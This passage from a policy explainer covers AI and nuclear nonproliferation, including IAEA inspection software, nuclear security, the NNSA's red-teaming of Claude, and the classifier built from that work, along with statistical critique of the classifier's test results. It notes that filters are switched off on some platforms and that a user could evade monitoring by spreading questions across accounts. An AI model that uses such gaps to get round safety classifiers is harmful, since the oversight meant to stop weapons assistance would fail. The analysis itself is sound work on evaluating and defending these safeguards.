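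Physical evidence also matters because an accused government will ask for reasons, and a neural network's score is a poor answer if nobody can say which features of an image produced it. Some governments already distrust the IAEA's judgment. Officials of one member state told GAO that they feared subjectivity in how the agency assesses each country and saw no clear numerical criteria. American officials replied that such criticism is often political. Both may be right, but unexplained scores would strengthen the criticism. The IAEA can avoid most of this problem by using scores only to decide where to look and basing any accusation on what inspectors then find. When the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, the case concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations where inspectors had found traces of uranium.

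Accusing a country of hiding nuclear activity can make it less cooperative, even when the evidence is good. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea after its own measurements contradicted the country's declaration. North Korea refused to admit the inspectors and announced that it would leave the NPT.

Confidentiality is another limit on the software. Governments give the agency plant designs and material accounts on the understanding that it will protect them, so its staff can't feed these documents to a commercial model on someone else's servers. This is why its chatbot runs offline. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to test the tools, which is probably one reason published accuracy figures are so scarce.

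Grossi promises that people will stay in charge, telling NDTV that the agency is "never going to be doing anything without the critical eye of our experts". This protects governments from false accusations based on software errors, provided that the experts have time to examine each flag and the confidence to reject it. It does less to prevent missed detections, because experts review what the software has flagged and may never see the rest. Inspectors could reduce that risk by watching a random sample of the unflagged footage, though this would take up some of the time the software had saved them.

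### What Iran shows about access

On 12 June 2025, the day of the board's finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that day and the agency stopped its verification work in the country. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

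Iran's highly enriched uranium is the larger worry. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of such material within a month. An IAEA (2026) report on Iran recalls that by the end of July 2025 the agency was telling the country that a check of its stock was overdue. In March 2026 Grossi told the board that Iran still let inspectors into sites that had not been attacked, but gave neither reports on the attacked sites nor access to them. An interim accord between Iran and the United States in June did not settle the matter. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Grossi insisting that the accord required inspections, two days after an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that none were planned. Inspectors entered the Bushehr power plant in September, but the missing information concerns other sites.

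The International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of about 440 kilograms for Iran's most enriched uranium dates from 13 June 2025. Iran hasn't told the agency how much survived that month's attacks on its nuclear sites or where it is. Software could examine every satellite picture taken since then and list each lorry seen at a tunnel entrance, but it couldn't measure what the lorries carried. When inspectors return, the first aim of Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, is to check whether its seals are intact and whether any material is missing. The lack of information isn't evidence that Iran has diverted any uranium, but remote analysis can't rule it out.

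When a state cooperates, machines can do some of the work of absent inspectors, as they have in Ukraine. After Russia's invasion, cameras, electronic seals and radiation monitors, most of them sending data automatically, helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at sites its staff couldn't reach. The equipment wasn't enough by itself. In November 2022, inspectors who had reached one Ukrainian site still couldn't check the material in one facility, because shelling had left too little electricity to lift a five-tonne shield. For that year, the IAEA could conclude that Ukraine's declared material remained in peaceful use, but it couldn't rule out hidden material.

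### Monitoring built into new reactors

Governments and companies are planning reactors that will be harder to inspect than today's. In a molten salt reactor the fuel is a liquid that flows continuously, so inspectors have no fuel rods to count and may need meters on the pipes instead. Pyroprocessing, a newer way of reprocessing spent fuel in hot molten salt, gives inspectors no tank of evenly mixed liquid to sample. Small reactors on islands or in remote regions would take inspectors longer to reach. By 2022 companies in 18 countries were working on more than 80 small reactor designs.

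The IAEA's answer is "safeguards by design", which means planning for inspection while a plant is still being designed. Designers can leave room for cameras, put sensors where nuclear material has to pass, and provide power and a secure data link. An IAEA evaluator explains in World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* that this lowers the burden on the operator and avoids costly alterations later. The most advanced trial is in Finland, where the agency is working with the Finnish authorities and the European Commission on a system that will process monitoring data in near real time from the repository and the plant that will seal spent fuel for burial. Monitoring before burial matters because inspectors may not be able to reach the fuel afterward.

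Early planning could also give AI better data, since designers can choose sensors that suit the software. But software that detects abnormal operation needs a record of normal operation, and a new type of reactor has none. Simulations can supply some of this data until the first plants have run for some years.

American companies hope to export many of these reactors, but their engineers may know little about safeguards because the NPT doesn't oblige the United States to accept inspections. The National Nuclear Security Administration has run a programme to teach them since 2021, and spent $3.2 million on it in 2022. The IAEA treats safeguards by design as voluntary, so a company can still sell a reactor that has no suitable place for an inspection camera.

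## Could AI help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant?

A terrorist group that wanted a bomb would have to steal its fissile material, since it can't make any. Lackner and Kara consider access to the material the main obstacle, because enough information for a crude device may already be public, though a modern weapon is probably beyond such a group.

In *Nuclear Security*, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 20 states with at least a kilogram of bomb material, down from 40 in 2005. Sabotage does not require any, because an attacker could try to make a working nuclear plant release radiation.

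### Guards and inspectors

Specialists call the work of preventing theft and sabotage nuclear security, and distinguish it from safeguards.

| | Safeguards | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Possible culprit | A government diverting its own material | Thieves, terrorists, disloyal staff |
| Who does the work | IAEA inspectors | The state and the plant's operator |
| The IAEA's role | Inspects under binding agreements | Publishes guidance and advises on request |
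| Threshold for plutonium | 8 kg | 2 kg |
| Threshold for highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 5 kg of uranium-235 |

A government might account honestly for all its plutonium but guard it poorly, or guard its nuclear material well while secretly diverting it.

The thresholds differ because inspectors use the significant quantity to plan their visits, while the security thresholds mark the start of Category I, the class of fresh material that needs the strictest protection. The security thresholds come from an international convention on protecting nuclear material and don't show how much material a bomb requires.

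The IAEA can't order a country to guard its plants better. It sends a team of advisers if the government asks, but only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities have requested one in the past five years, according to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026). Diplomats also tend to discuss nuclear security separately from nonproliferation. Since 2016, most talks on nuclear security have taken place at dedicated IAEA conferences or at meetings on the convention, according to Findlay's *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime* (2024).

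People who already work at a site are the biggest worry. NTI reports that insiders took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or act of sabotage whose details are known. Investigators never identified who sabotaged Belgium's Doel 4 reactor in 2014, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had left earlier to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules that require two or three people to be present.

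### The Vienna project

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier models, brought together nuclear security experts and AI developers, who had seldom talked to one another. The two organisations held virtual meetings in July and October and consulted experts from both fields outside the meetings. Lackner and Kara wrote up the results. Lackner used to be a senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and Kara manages AI safety work at the Frontier Model Forum, which paid for the project.

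They chose nuclear security partly because people can discuss it without weapons secrets, although plants also keep their security arrangements confidential.

The organisers limited the discussion to the theft of Category I material and to sabotage serious enough to cause what the IAEA calls "unacceptable radiological consequences". Each state sets that level for itself, but it generally means harm to people outside the site. They left out attacks on AI systems that a plant uses, and strong radioactive sources, which are much more widespread than bomb material and are found in more than 150 countries.

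The project therefore concerns very rare events with very grave consequences, unlike ordinary thefts. The IAEA's database of incidents with nuclear and other radioactive material lists 730 thefts between 1993 and 2025, about 55 per cent of which happened during authorised transport (Dalton 2026, *IAEA Says About 55% Of Nuclear And Radioactive Material Thefts Since 1993*). In the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent. The Vienna discussions concentrated on attacks on facilities and gave less attention to material in transport.

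### What the experts thought AI would add

The participants worried most about a model's ability to draw conclusions from large amounts of scattered public information. Much has been published about civilian nuclear sites, but it is so long and technical that few would-be attackers could understand it without help. AI would therefore help mainly with choosing a target and planning an attack. Lackner and Kara expect it to speed up known methods more than create new ones. They add that an attacker would probably still need physical access to the most dangerous sites.

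*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's own summary of the project, explains why access is hard to get. Operators surround a target with several independent barriers, so that one failure doesn't expose it, and put the strongest protection around the most sensitive material. They also keep some details secret to make attacks harder to plan. AI could weaken that secrecy, but an attacker who learns where a vault is still has to break into it.

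Insiders have authorized access and their colleagues' trust, which a model can't supply. A model could give an outsider some of an insider's knowledge, which may be why the experts expected most of the help to come at the planning stage. They also feared that models could help outsiders deceive or recruit staff, which would be a way to exploit insiders' access and trust.

The experts disagreed about how much of this is new. Some pointed out that software could sift large amounts of data long before the latest models. But older search tools mostly find documents, while a model can also explain them, which matters most to a group without engineers. The project's evidence consists of expert discussion, and Lackner and Kara cite no theft or sabotage that AI made easier.

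Researchers could measure how much a model helps by inventing a plant, writing the kind of public documents that a real one produces, and comparing what people learn from them with a model and with an ordinary search engine. That would require no real secrets. The Frontier Model Forum lists tests that avoid sensitive information among its possible next steps, but hasn't described a design.

In December 2025 the two organisations held a half-day meeting in Vienna, followed by a panel with speakers from the IAEA and INTERPOL. According to VCDNP, participants cited the rise in cybercrime as an example of how AI can help less skilled criminals. The comparison is limited because stealing nuclear material, unlike stealing passwords, can require getting past armed guards.

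The concern about AI applies more to computer attacks on nuclear plants. Fuming Jiang, director of the IAEA's Office of Safety and Security Coordination, told NDTV that hackers have got into nuclear power plants. The best-known case is the 2019 intrusion at Kudankulam in India. NTI describes it as an attack on "mission-critical" systems, but NDTV reports that it reached only the administrative network and that the software was designed to gather information. The plant had isolated its reactor controls from that network. Experts warn that such isolation isn't foolproof, and new small reactors will rely more on automation and sometimes on remote operation.

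The Vienna findings on computer attacks are the ones most likely to be out of date. According to VCDNP, panellists at an IAEA conference in May 2026 were already discussing the implications of AI models that are good at finding software weaknesses.

### Who should do something about it

Lackner and Kara want AI developers to stop their models from working out non-public details of sensitive sites, such as layouts. They don't think controls inside the models can be enough. Nuclear sites vary too much, and much of what a developer would need to know about them is secret. Users can also remove the controls from models they download, and some developers may never add any. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the nuclear sector.

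This conclusion suits the AI companies whose association paid for the work. But the argument about downloadable models is sound, because no promise by a company that runs its models on its own servers would change what people can do with a model they have already downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum itself was less definite a few weeks later. It wrote that it was very uncertain which industry was best placed to act, but suggested that testing and strengthening the plants might be a better use of effort than concentrating on AI capabilities.

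It also gave a reason this problem is awkward for AI companies. Some knowledge in biology and chemistry is dangerous in itself, but in nuclear security the danger usually depends on what a fact reveals about a particular site, so a developer can't easily draw up a list of forbidden subjects.

For operators and regulators, Lackner and Kara recommend:

- managing data with the abilities of current models in mind;
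- analysing physical protection, computer security and safety systems together, since one weakness may affect them all;
- preparing for attackers who use AI to write code;
- checking suppliers more carefully, including whether they are who they claim to be;
- training staff to recognise more convincing attempts to deceive or recruit them.

They warn regulators against a fixed checklist, because models change too fast. They also propose regular, informal and non-attributable meetings between AI developers and nuclear security specialists, since few people know both fields.

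In *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2026) draw on a separate workshop with 20 technical experts on AI and networked sensors in nuclear plants. They call preventing every attack unrealistic and recommend that operators instead make sure that digital systems can't affect the most basic safety functions and that a plant can return quickly to safe operation after an incident. This is good advice even if AI helps attackers very little, because it also protects against insiders and ordinary software faults.

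### The trouble with public documents

Civilian nuclear power is an unusually open industry. Regulators publish licence applications and environmental studies, and court cases make more information public. Residents can use these records to challenge a plant, and independent engineers can use them to check the regulator's work. The panel in Vienna said the amount of public information distinguishes nuclear sites from other critical infrastructure.

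The Frontier Model Forum points out that this openness may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them one by one. That work provided some unintended protection. AI models remove much of it, even if regulators publish the same information as before.

Regulators could publish less, but that would make it harder for the public to discover safety problems. Withdrawing old documents would achieve little, since copies exist and developers may already have trained models on them. One regulator also could not solve the problem alone, because documents about one plant can reveal information about another of the same design.

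Withholding guard rosters is easy to justify, since residents don't need them and states already treat such details as sensitive. The decision is much harder for safety analyses, because the public needs to know how a reactor could fail in order to judge whether the operator has done enough to prevent it, and the same explanation might interest a saboteur.

The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), a draft guide, advises governments to consider whether documents that are harmless separately become sensitive together. It also warns that classifying too much adds expense and conflicts with transparency, while classifying too little exposes information that needs protection. The advice will be difficult to apply because, as the draft acknowledges, the person assessing a document may not see how an adversary could use it.

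StJohn-Green, in *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, welcomes the change. The 2015 guide that the new draft would replace mainly covers protecting documents themselves, by labelling them and locking them up, which doesn't help if someone can reconstruct the contents from other sources. Under the draft, operators would also be expected to plan how to keep a plant secure after information has leaked, which may be more practical than trying to foresee every combination of sources.

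A regulator could learn more about what its public archive reveals by giving the archive to a capable model and asking security staff to judge the model's inferences. The results would have to stay secret, but they could show whether a few documents cause most of the risk. If so, the regulator could restrict those documents and leave the rest open.

In December 2025 the IAEA agreed to work with Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, on AI tools that would make the agency's unclassified information more accessible, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*. That seems reasonable for general publications, which are meant to be read, but it would be riskier for detailed records of individual plants.

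### Follow-up in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's summary, published on 30 January 2026, said that future work might include shared descriptions of the most plausible threats, as well as the tests mentioned above. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the page for its continuing programme, says the Forum will release material only after expert review, because publications on the subject could help or attract attackers. This is prudent, but it means that outsiders may not learn much about what the companies find.

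The IAEA has taken up the question that the Vienna project left out. It invited research organisations to join a project on protecting the AI systems that nuclear facilities use, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. At the IAEA's May 2026 conference on computer security, Mara Zarka of the VCDNP argued that commercial AI could make attacks on nuclear facilities more feasible, and that defenders could also use AI, for example to detect malicious software.

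VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that participants at a June workshop feared AI developers were moving too fast for regulators, and that attackers were learning to use AI faster than the people who protect nuclear sites. They also discussed how regulators could give operators useful guidance without writing detailed rules about AI.

The IAEA faces the same choice as it revises its main recommendations on protecting nuclear material and plants, which date from 2011. NTI wants the new text to require programmes against insider threats, continuous monitoring of new dangers, and attention to computer security throughout. But NTI would put technical methods in lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster.

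## How are AI models kept from helping with nuclear weapons?

The danger of revealing a fact about a nuclear plant often depends on the site, but American law treats nuclear weapon design as secret everywhere. An AI company therefore needs the government's help to lawfully collect the answers for grading its own model.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls information of this kind "restricted data". Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret as soon as someone creates it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such data "born secret". *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that it is a crime to communicate or receive restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so.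 The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked it out from public information. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article would reveal "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. A few months later a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was right.

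A language model can combine scattered public sources into one explanation, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would treat a model's instructions for a bomb as restricted data, even if the model had learned only from public text. They add that the secretary of energy could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

Companies that speak openly about the danger may face an extra legal risk. Once the government had shown that Morland's article could do harm, the judge largely assumed that the magazine had reason to believe it could. A company's own published warnings could therefore count against it. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to seeing such risks in its models. If Zhang and Henderson are right, the law discourages the openness that safety testing needs. One abandoned case, which binds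 no other court, is weak support for that conclusion. But few companies would want to test it themselves, and asking the government for help is much safer.

### Anthropic and the weapons agency

In April 2024, specialists from the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, began attacking Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to find its weaknesses, a practice called "red teaming". They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic told Axios it believed that no frontier model had been in one before. The agency's staff could ask questions that the company could not lawfully write, and could recognise a correct answer.

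After a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a filter. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic was allowed to see, so the company learned what dangerous questions look like without receiving the secret answers. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and concerning, much as a spam filter sorts email.

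Neither side could test the classifier on real data, because the NNSA had to protect classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labelled each prompt, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

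In its technical account, Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. By 21 August 2025, the company was using it on some of Claude's live traffic (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

Real conversations were harder to classify than the artificial ones. News from the Middle East, presumably the June 2025 strikes on Iran, led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations by mistake. Another Anthropic tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, correctly labelled them as discussion of current events. The classifier also flagged some of the company's own red teamers, who did not know that it was running. This shows that the classifier works on blunt test questions, but it is weak evidence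 of how well it would detect someone trying to disguise a real project.

### What 300 prompts can show

The three published percentages reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent must equal the miss rate of 5.2 per cent multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. Call that share h:

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h = 0.73

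Almost three-quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful. The published figures would fit a test of 316 prompts, 231 harmful and 85 harmless, in which the classifier missed 12 of the harmful ones.

With so few prompts, chance could shift the results a little. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. This gives about 2 percentage points either way for overall accuracy and about 3 for the detection rate, which depends only on the 231 harmful prompts. The true detection rate therefore probably lies between 92 and 98 per cent.

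That range applies only to prompts like those in the test. Anthropic based the test prompts on the agency's examples and the classifier on the agency's list, so the test contained the kinds of question both organizations had already anticipated. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the system. If it reused prompts, the classifier would do somewhat worse on new ones.

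Even with no false alarms on 85 harmless prompts, the classifier's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5 per cent. If the classifier flags a fraction f of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of N is (1 − f)^N, or roughly e^(−fN) when f is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when fN is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), so zero false alarms in N prompts rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/N.

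A false-positive rate of 3.5 per cent would matter a great deal because concerning conversations are rare. Most flags would be false, as most alarms would be in a worldwide search for hidden nuclear plants. Nobody has published how rare these conversations are, but if they were one in 100,000, ten million conversations would include 100 of them, and the classifier would catch about 95. The number of false flags would depend on how often it wrongly flags each kind of conversation.

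| Assumed false alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% of all harmless conversations | 350,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.1% of all harmless conversations | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 3.5% of harmless nuclear conversations, none elsewhere | 350 | about 1 in 5 |
| 0.001% of all harmless conversations | 100 | about half |

The first row is almost certainly too pessimistic. The harmless prompts in the test seem to have been about nuclear subjects, which are the hardest to classify. A request for a recipe is very unlikely to set off the classifier. The third row assumes that one conversation in a thousand touches on something nuclear and that the classifier makes mistakes only in those conversations. Reviewers could handle 350 false flags. But the test can't show which row is closest to the truth. Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 harmless prompts without a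 false alarm to demonstrate the last row's rate with the same method. It could more easily count the flags on live traffic and publish how many proved real, which would reveal nothing about weapons.

A second check makes a high false alarm rate tolerable. For its general defences against misuse, Anthropic has built a two-stage system in which a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. More mistakes are acceptable at the first stage because the user never notices them. In the second row of the table, a second stage that cleared 99 per cent of the false flags would leave 100, about as many as in the last row. It would probably clear some real cases too.

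The nuclear classifier's coverage may matter more than its accuracy. Anthropic hasn't said what share of traffic it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, it would catch fewer than ten of the 100 concerning conversations. It would be much better at catching persistent users. If the system picked conversations at random and judged each independently, someone who held 20 such conversations on one account would have about an 86 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. A careful user could spread the questions over many accounts.

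Filters can also be off where a company believes they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms its contractors used between May 2025 and April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The nuclear classifier is a different tool, but the episode shows that a detection rate measured in a test applies only to the traffic a classifier runs on.

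### Is there anything to filter?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater", according to the institute. In her view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to protect.

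In Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*, Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories says that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to the National Nuclear Security Administration's work because they lack access to the specialised data. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have built their own prototype. Each laboratory trains it on its own data and shares only the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

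But a professional weapons designer asks harder questions than a beginner does, so a model that disappoints Sandia's staff could still help a newcomer. Morland needed no secret documents, and in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed a bomb on paper from public information. The government then classified Phillips's work. Khlaaf's argument also depends on models being unable to work out what they haven't read, which is a less safe assumption now that the best models have begun solving unpublished physics problems. Still, nobody outside the secret tests has shown that Claude can supply the missing parts of a weapon design.

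Anthropic doesn't claim publicly that Claude can help with nuclear weapons. It justifies the work by saying that it needs to watch for dangerous knowledge as models become more capable. This is a reasonable precaution, since the testing and the classifier together took more than a year, and a filter would be of little use if it arrived after models had gained dangerous knowledge. It is a weaker reason for confidence in the product, because a model that knows nothing dangerous would pass every safety test, and outsiders can't tell whether the red teamers failed to get secrets out of Claude or found that it had none.

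Outsiders can't check the classifier. The indicators and test prompts are not public because a list of warning signs would help people avoid them. The NNSA helped design the system and then judged its labels, so nobody independent has reviewed it. Specialists from outside both organisations who hold security clearances could repeat the test on new prompts and publish only the score.

Another objection is that safety work gives private companies a way into the nuclear weapons complex. The classifier project gave Anthropic fairly little, since the NNSA kept its secrets and handed over a list. Companies have gained much more through ordinary contracts, so concerns about corporate access should probably start there. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes a 2025 agreement to put an OpenAI model on a Los Alamos supercomputer and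 let OpenAI researchers with security clearances review how scientists use it, including for work on securing nuclear weapons. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reported that in 2026 the NNSA, working with Amazon, authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted data. Brandon Williams, the agency's head, said that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI as it once did in supercomputing.

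Anthropic also depends on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), because it has no nuclear tests of its own for its models. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson saying a week later that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The order concerned the government's use of Claude and did not plainly forbid the NNSA to test it. Even so, the dispute over military use had put in doubt the only detailed nuclear testing arrangement that any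 AI company had described in public.

### What the companies promise

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and list the protections a model needs once it reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted twelve developers with such policies before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026.

Anthropic has reduced the nuclear provisions in its safety policy. The threshold it added in March 2025 for help to state weapons programmes covered nuclear weapons. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Another threshold, for AI that automates research, lists weapons development among the fields where very fast progress could threaten international security, but for now the company tests only for the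 automation of AI research. Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

Anthropic still covers nuclear weapons in a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the framework covers radiological and nuclear threats and uses a tiered system to judge how capable a model has become. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail such a plan.

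A state law now underpins a written commitment on a subject that has always been federal. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may override state rules on nuclear information, because Congress included no clause preserving the states' powers. They were discussing an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, that would have made developers liable if their models contributed to mass casualties. A duty to publish a risk assessment seems less likely to conflict with federal law, because it doesn't restrict nuclear information or punish anyone for releasing it.

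OpenAI has also made nuclear weapons less central to its policy. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one category. The second, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical threats and lists nuclear and radiological ones among the areas the company studies without applying its formal thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, keeps one threshold for all four kinds of weapon. A combined threshold does not require a company to test each kind equally, so a model could pass on biological tests alone.

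Companies can reasonably put biology first, because making a pathogen doesn't require an enrichment plant. But dropping the nuclear threshold removes a company's public commitment to act when a model reaches it. A worrying result from a secret government test would then have no set consequence under the company's voluntary policy.

### Government tests and shared tools

The American government's testing has broadened since 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the center had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

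Developers also give the centre versions of their models with weaker protections. Testing these versions shows what a model knows, while results from the finished product also depend on how well the company has hidden that knowledge. Testing for knowledge of nuclear weapons this way would partly answer Khlaaf, if the government ever published a conclusion. The Decoder links the expansion to the models' growing skill at finding software vulnerabilities and doesn't report any tests of nuclear knowledge. The centre would need the Energy Department's specialists to run such tests. Companies sign these agreements voluntarily, and the five agreements leave out many developers.

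Anthropic has offered what it learned to the rest of the industry through the Frontier Model Forum, which also took part in the Vienna project. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. However, a classifier tuned to one company's users and products must be tested again on another's, and Anthropic expects other developers to work with the NNSA themselves. Zhang and Henderson think that informal conversations with the government may work for a few large laboratories, but that smaller developers need a clear procedure and a published standard for when a model raises a question of nuclear secrecy.

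### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, where it can read the questions and refuse to answer. But users can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so nobody else sees the conversation. They can also delete the classifier or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer can reliably keep a model from revealing restricted data, only the model's outputs might be born secret. If anyone can extract the data from published weights, the weights, or the part of them that encodes the data, might have been secret since training. A company could in theory break the law by releasing a model that it didn't know contained restricted data. Nobody can recall copies of published weights, so any useful test has to come before release.

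Leaving sensitive documents out of the training data would help, but developers may not know which documents are sensitive, and a capable model may use general physics to work out some of the missing information. American law also has little power over foreign developers. The two open-weight models that Chandra and colleagues tested on physics problems came from Chinese companies, and none of the twelve developers on METR's list was Chinese.

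In that test, the open models were well behind the best closed one. Filters on closed models are most useful while that lead lasts, and they are better thought of as a delay than a barrier. A delay of a year or so is useful if governments use it to work on detection or on guarding material. Filters do least against a state, which would probably prefer a private model anyway, and most against a small group that wants the strongest help available and has to use someone else's service to get it.

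Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach once ordinary people can use models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest focusing on the steps that come after someone has the information, which for nuclear weapons mostly means protecting fissile material.

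## Does AI change which countries want nuclear technology or weapons?

AI may change how many governments want nuclear weapons, or want the plants that would let them build weapons later. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and their owners have already signed deals to buy nuclear power, which could help to spread enrichment, reprocessing and new reactor fuels. If AI makes submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, some governments may also lose confidence in their own nuclear arsenal or in that of the ally protecting them, though this effect is so far only hypothetical.

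### What AI companies have bought

Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025, while world demand grew by 3 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA, which is separate from the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA, expects data centres' consumption to double by 2030.

In *Beyond the Hype*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton and Schuessler (2026) calculated that the nuclear power deals Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced by March 2026 total up to 13 gigawatts, about the output of 13 large reactors. If every project succeeded, they would produce about 102 terawatt-hours a year, less than a fifth of a mid-range forecast of data-centre electricity demand in 2035.

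For nonproliferation, the kind of reactor matters more than the total capacity. About 6.4 of the 13 gigawatts come from existing plants, which use ordinary fuel. Meta is paying to keep reactors in Illinois, Ohio and Pennsylvania running, Amazon buys power from another Pennsylvania plant, and the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island will restart under a contract with Microsoft. The other 6.6 gigawatts would come from small reactors, and none of these designs yet operates commercially in the United States.

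The deals announced in October 2026 also favour old plants. Google contracted for 890 megawatts that Constellation Energy will add by upgrading 11 reactors, according to Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US*. Oracle will buy output from the Point Beach plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). Most of the promises involve small reactors. The IEA counts 45 gigawatts of conditional agreements between data centre operators and small-reactor projects, up from 25 at the end of 2024, but a conditional agreement costs a company little if the reactor is never built.

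The deals are mostly for American reactors to power American data centres, and the United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945, so the deals don't directly bring any new country closer to a bomb. They could do so indirectly if a design that AI companies helped to finance is later sold abroad, or if American decisions about fuel make it harder to ask other countries for restraint. AI is only one source of the new interest in nuclear power. The Belfer Center task force also lists climate change and economic development, and Pendleton and Schuessler note that many governments have been rethinking their nuclear policies since the energy shock of the 2026 war with Iran.

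### The fuels that worry analysts

| Fuel | AI companies' deals | Main worry | What limits the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary low-enriched uranium (up to 5 per cent) | Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, at existing plants | More demand for enrichment | Suppliers already sell it widely, and inspectors know it well |
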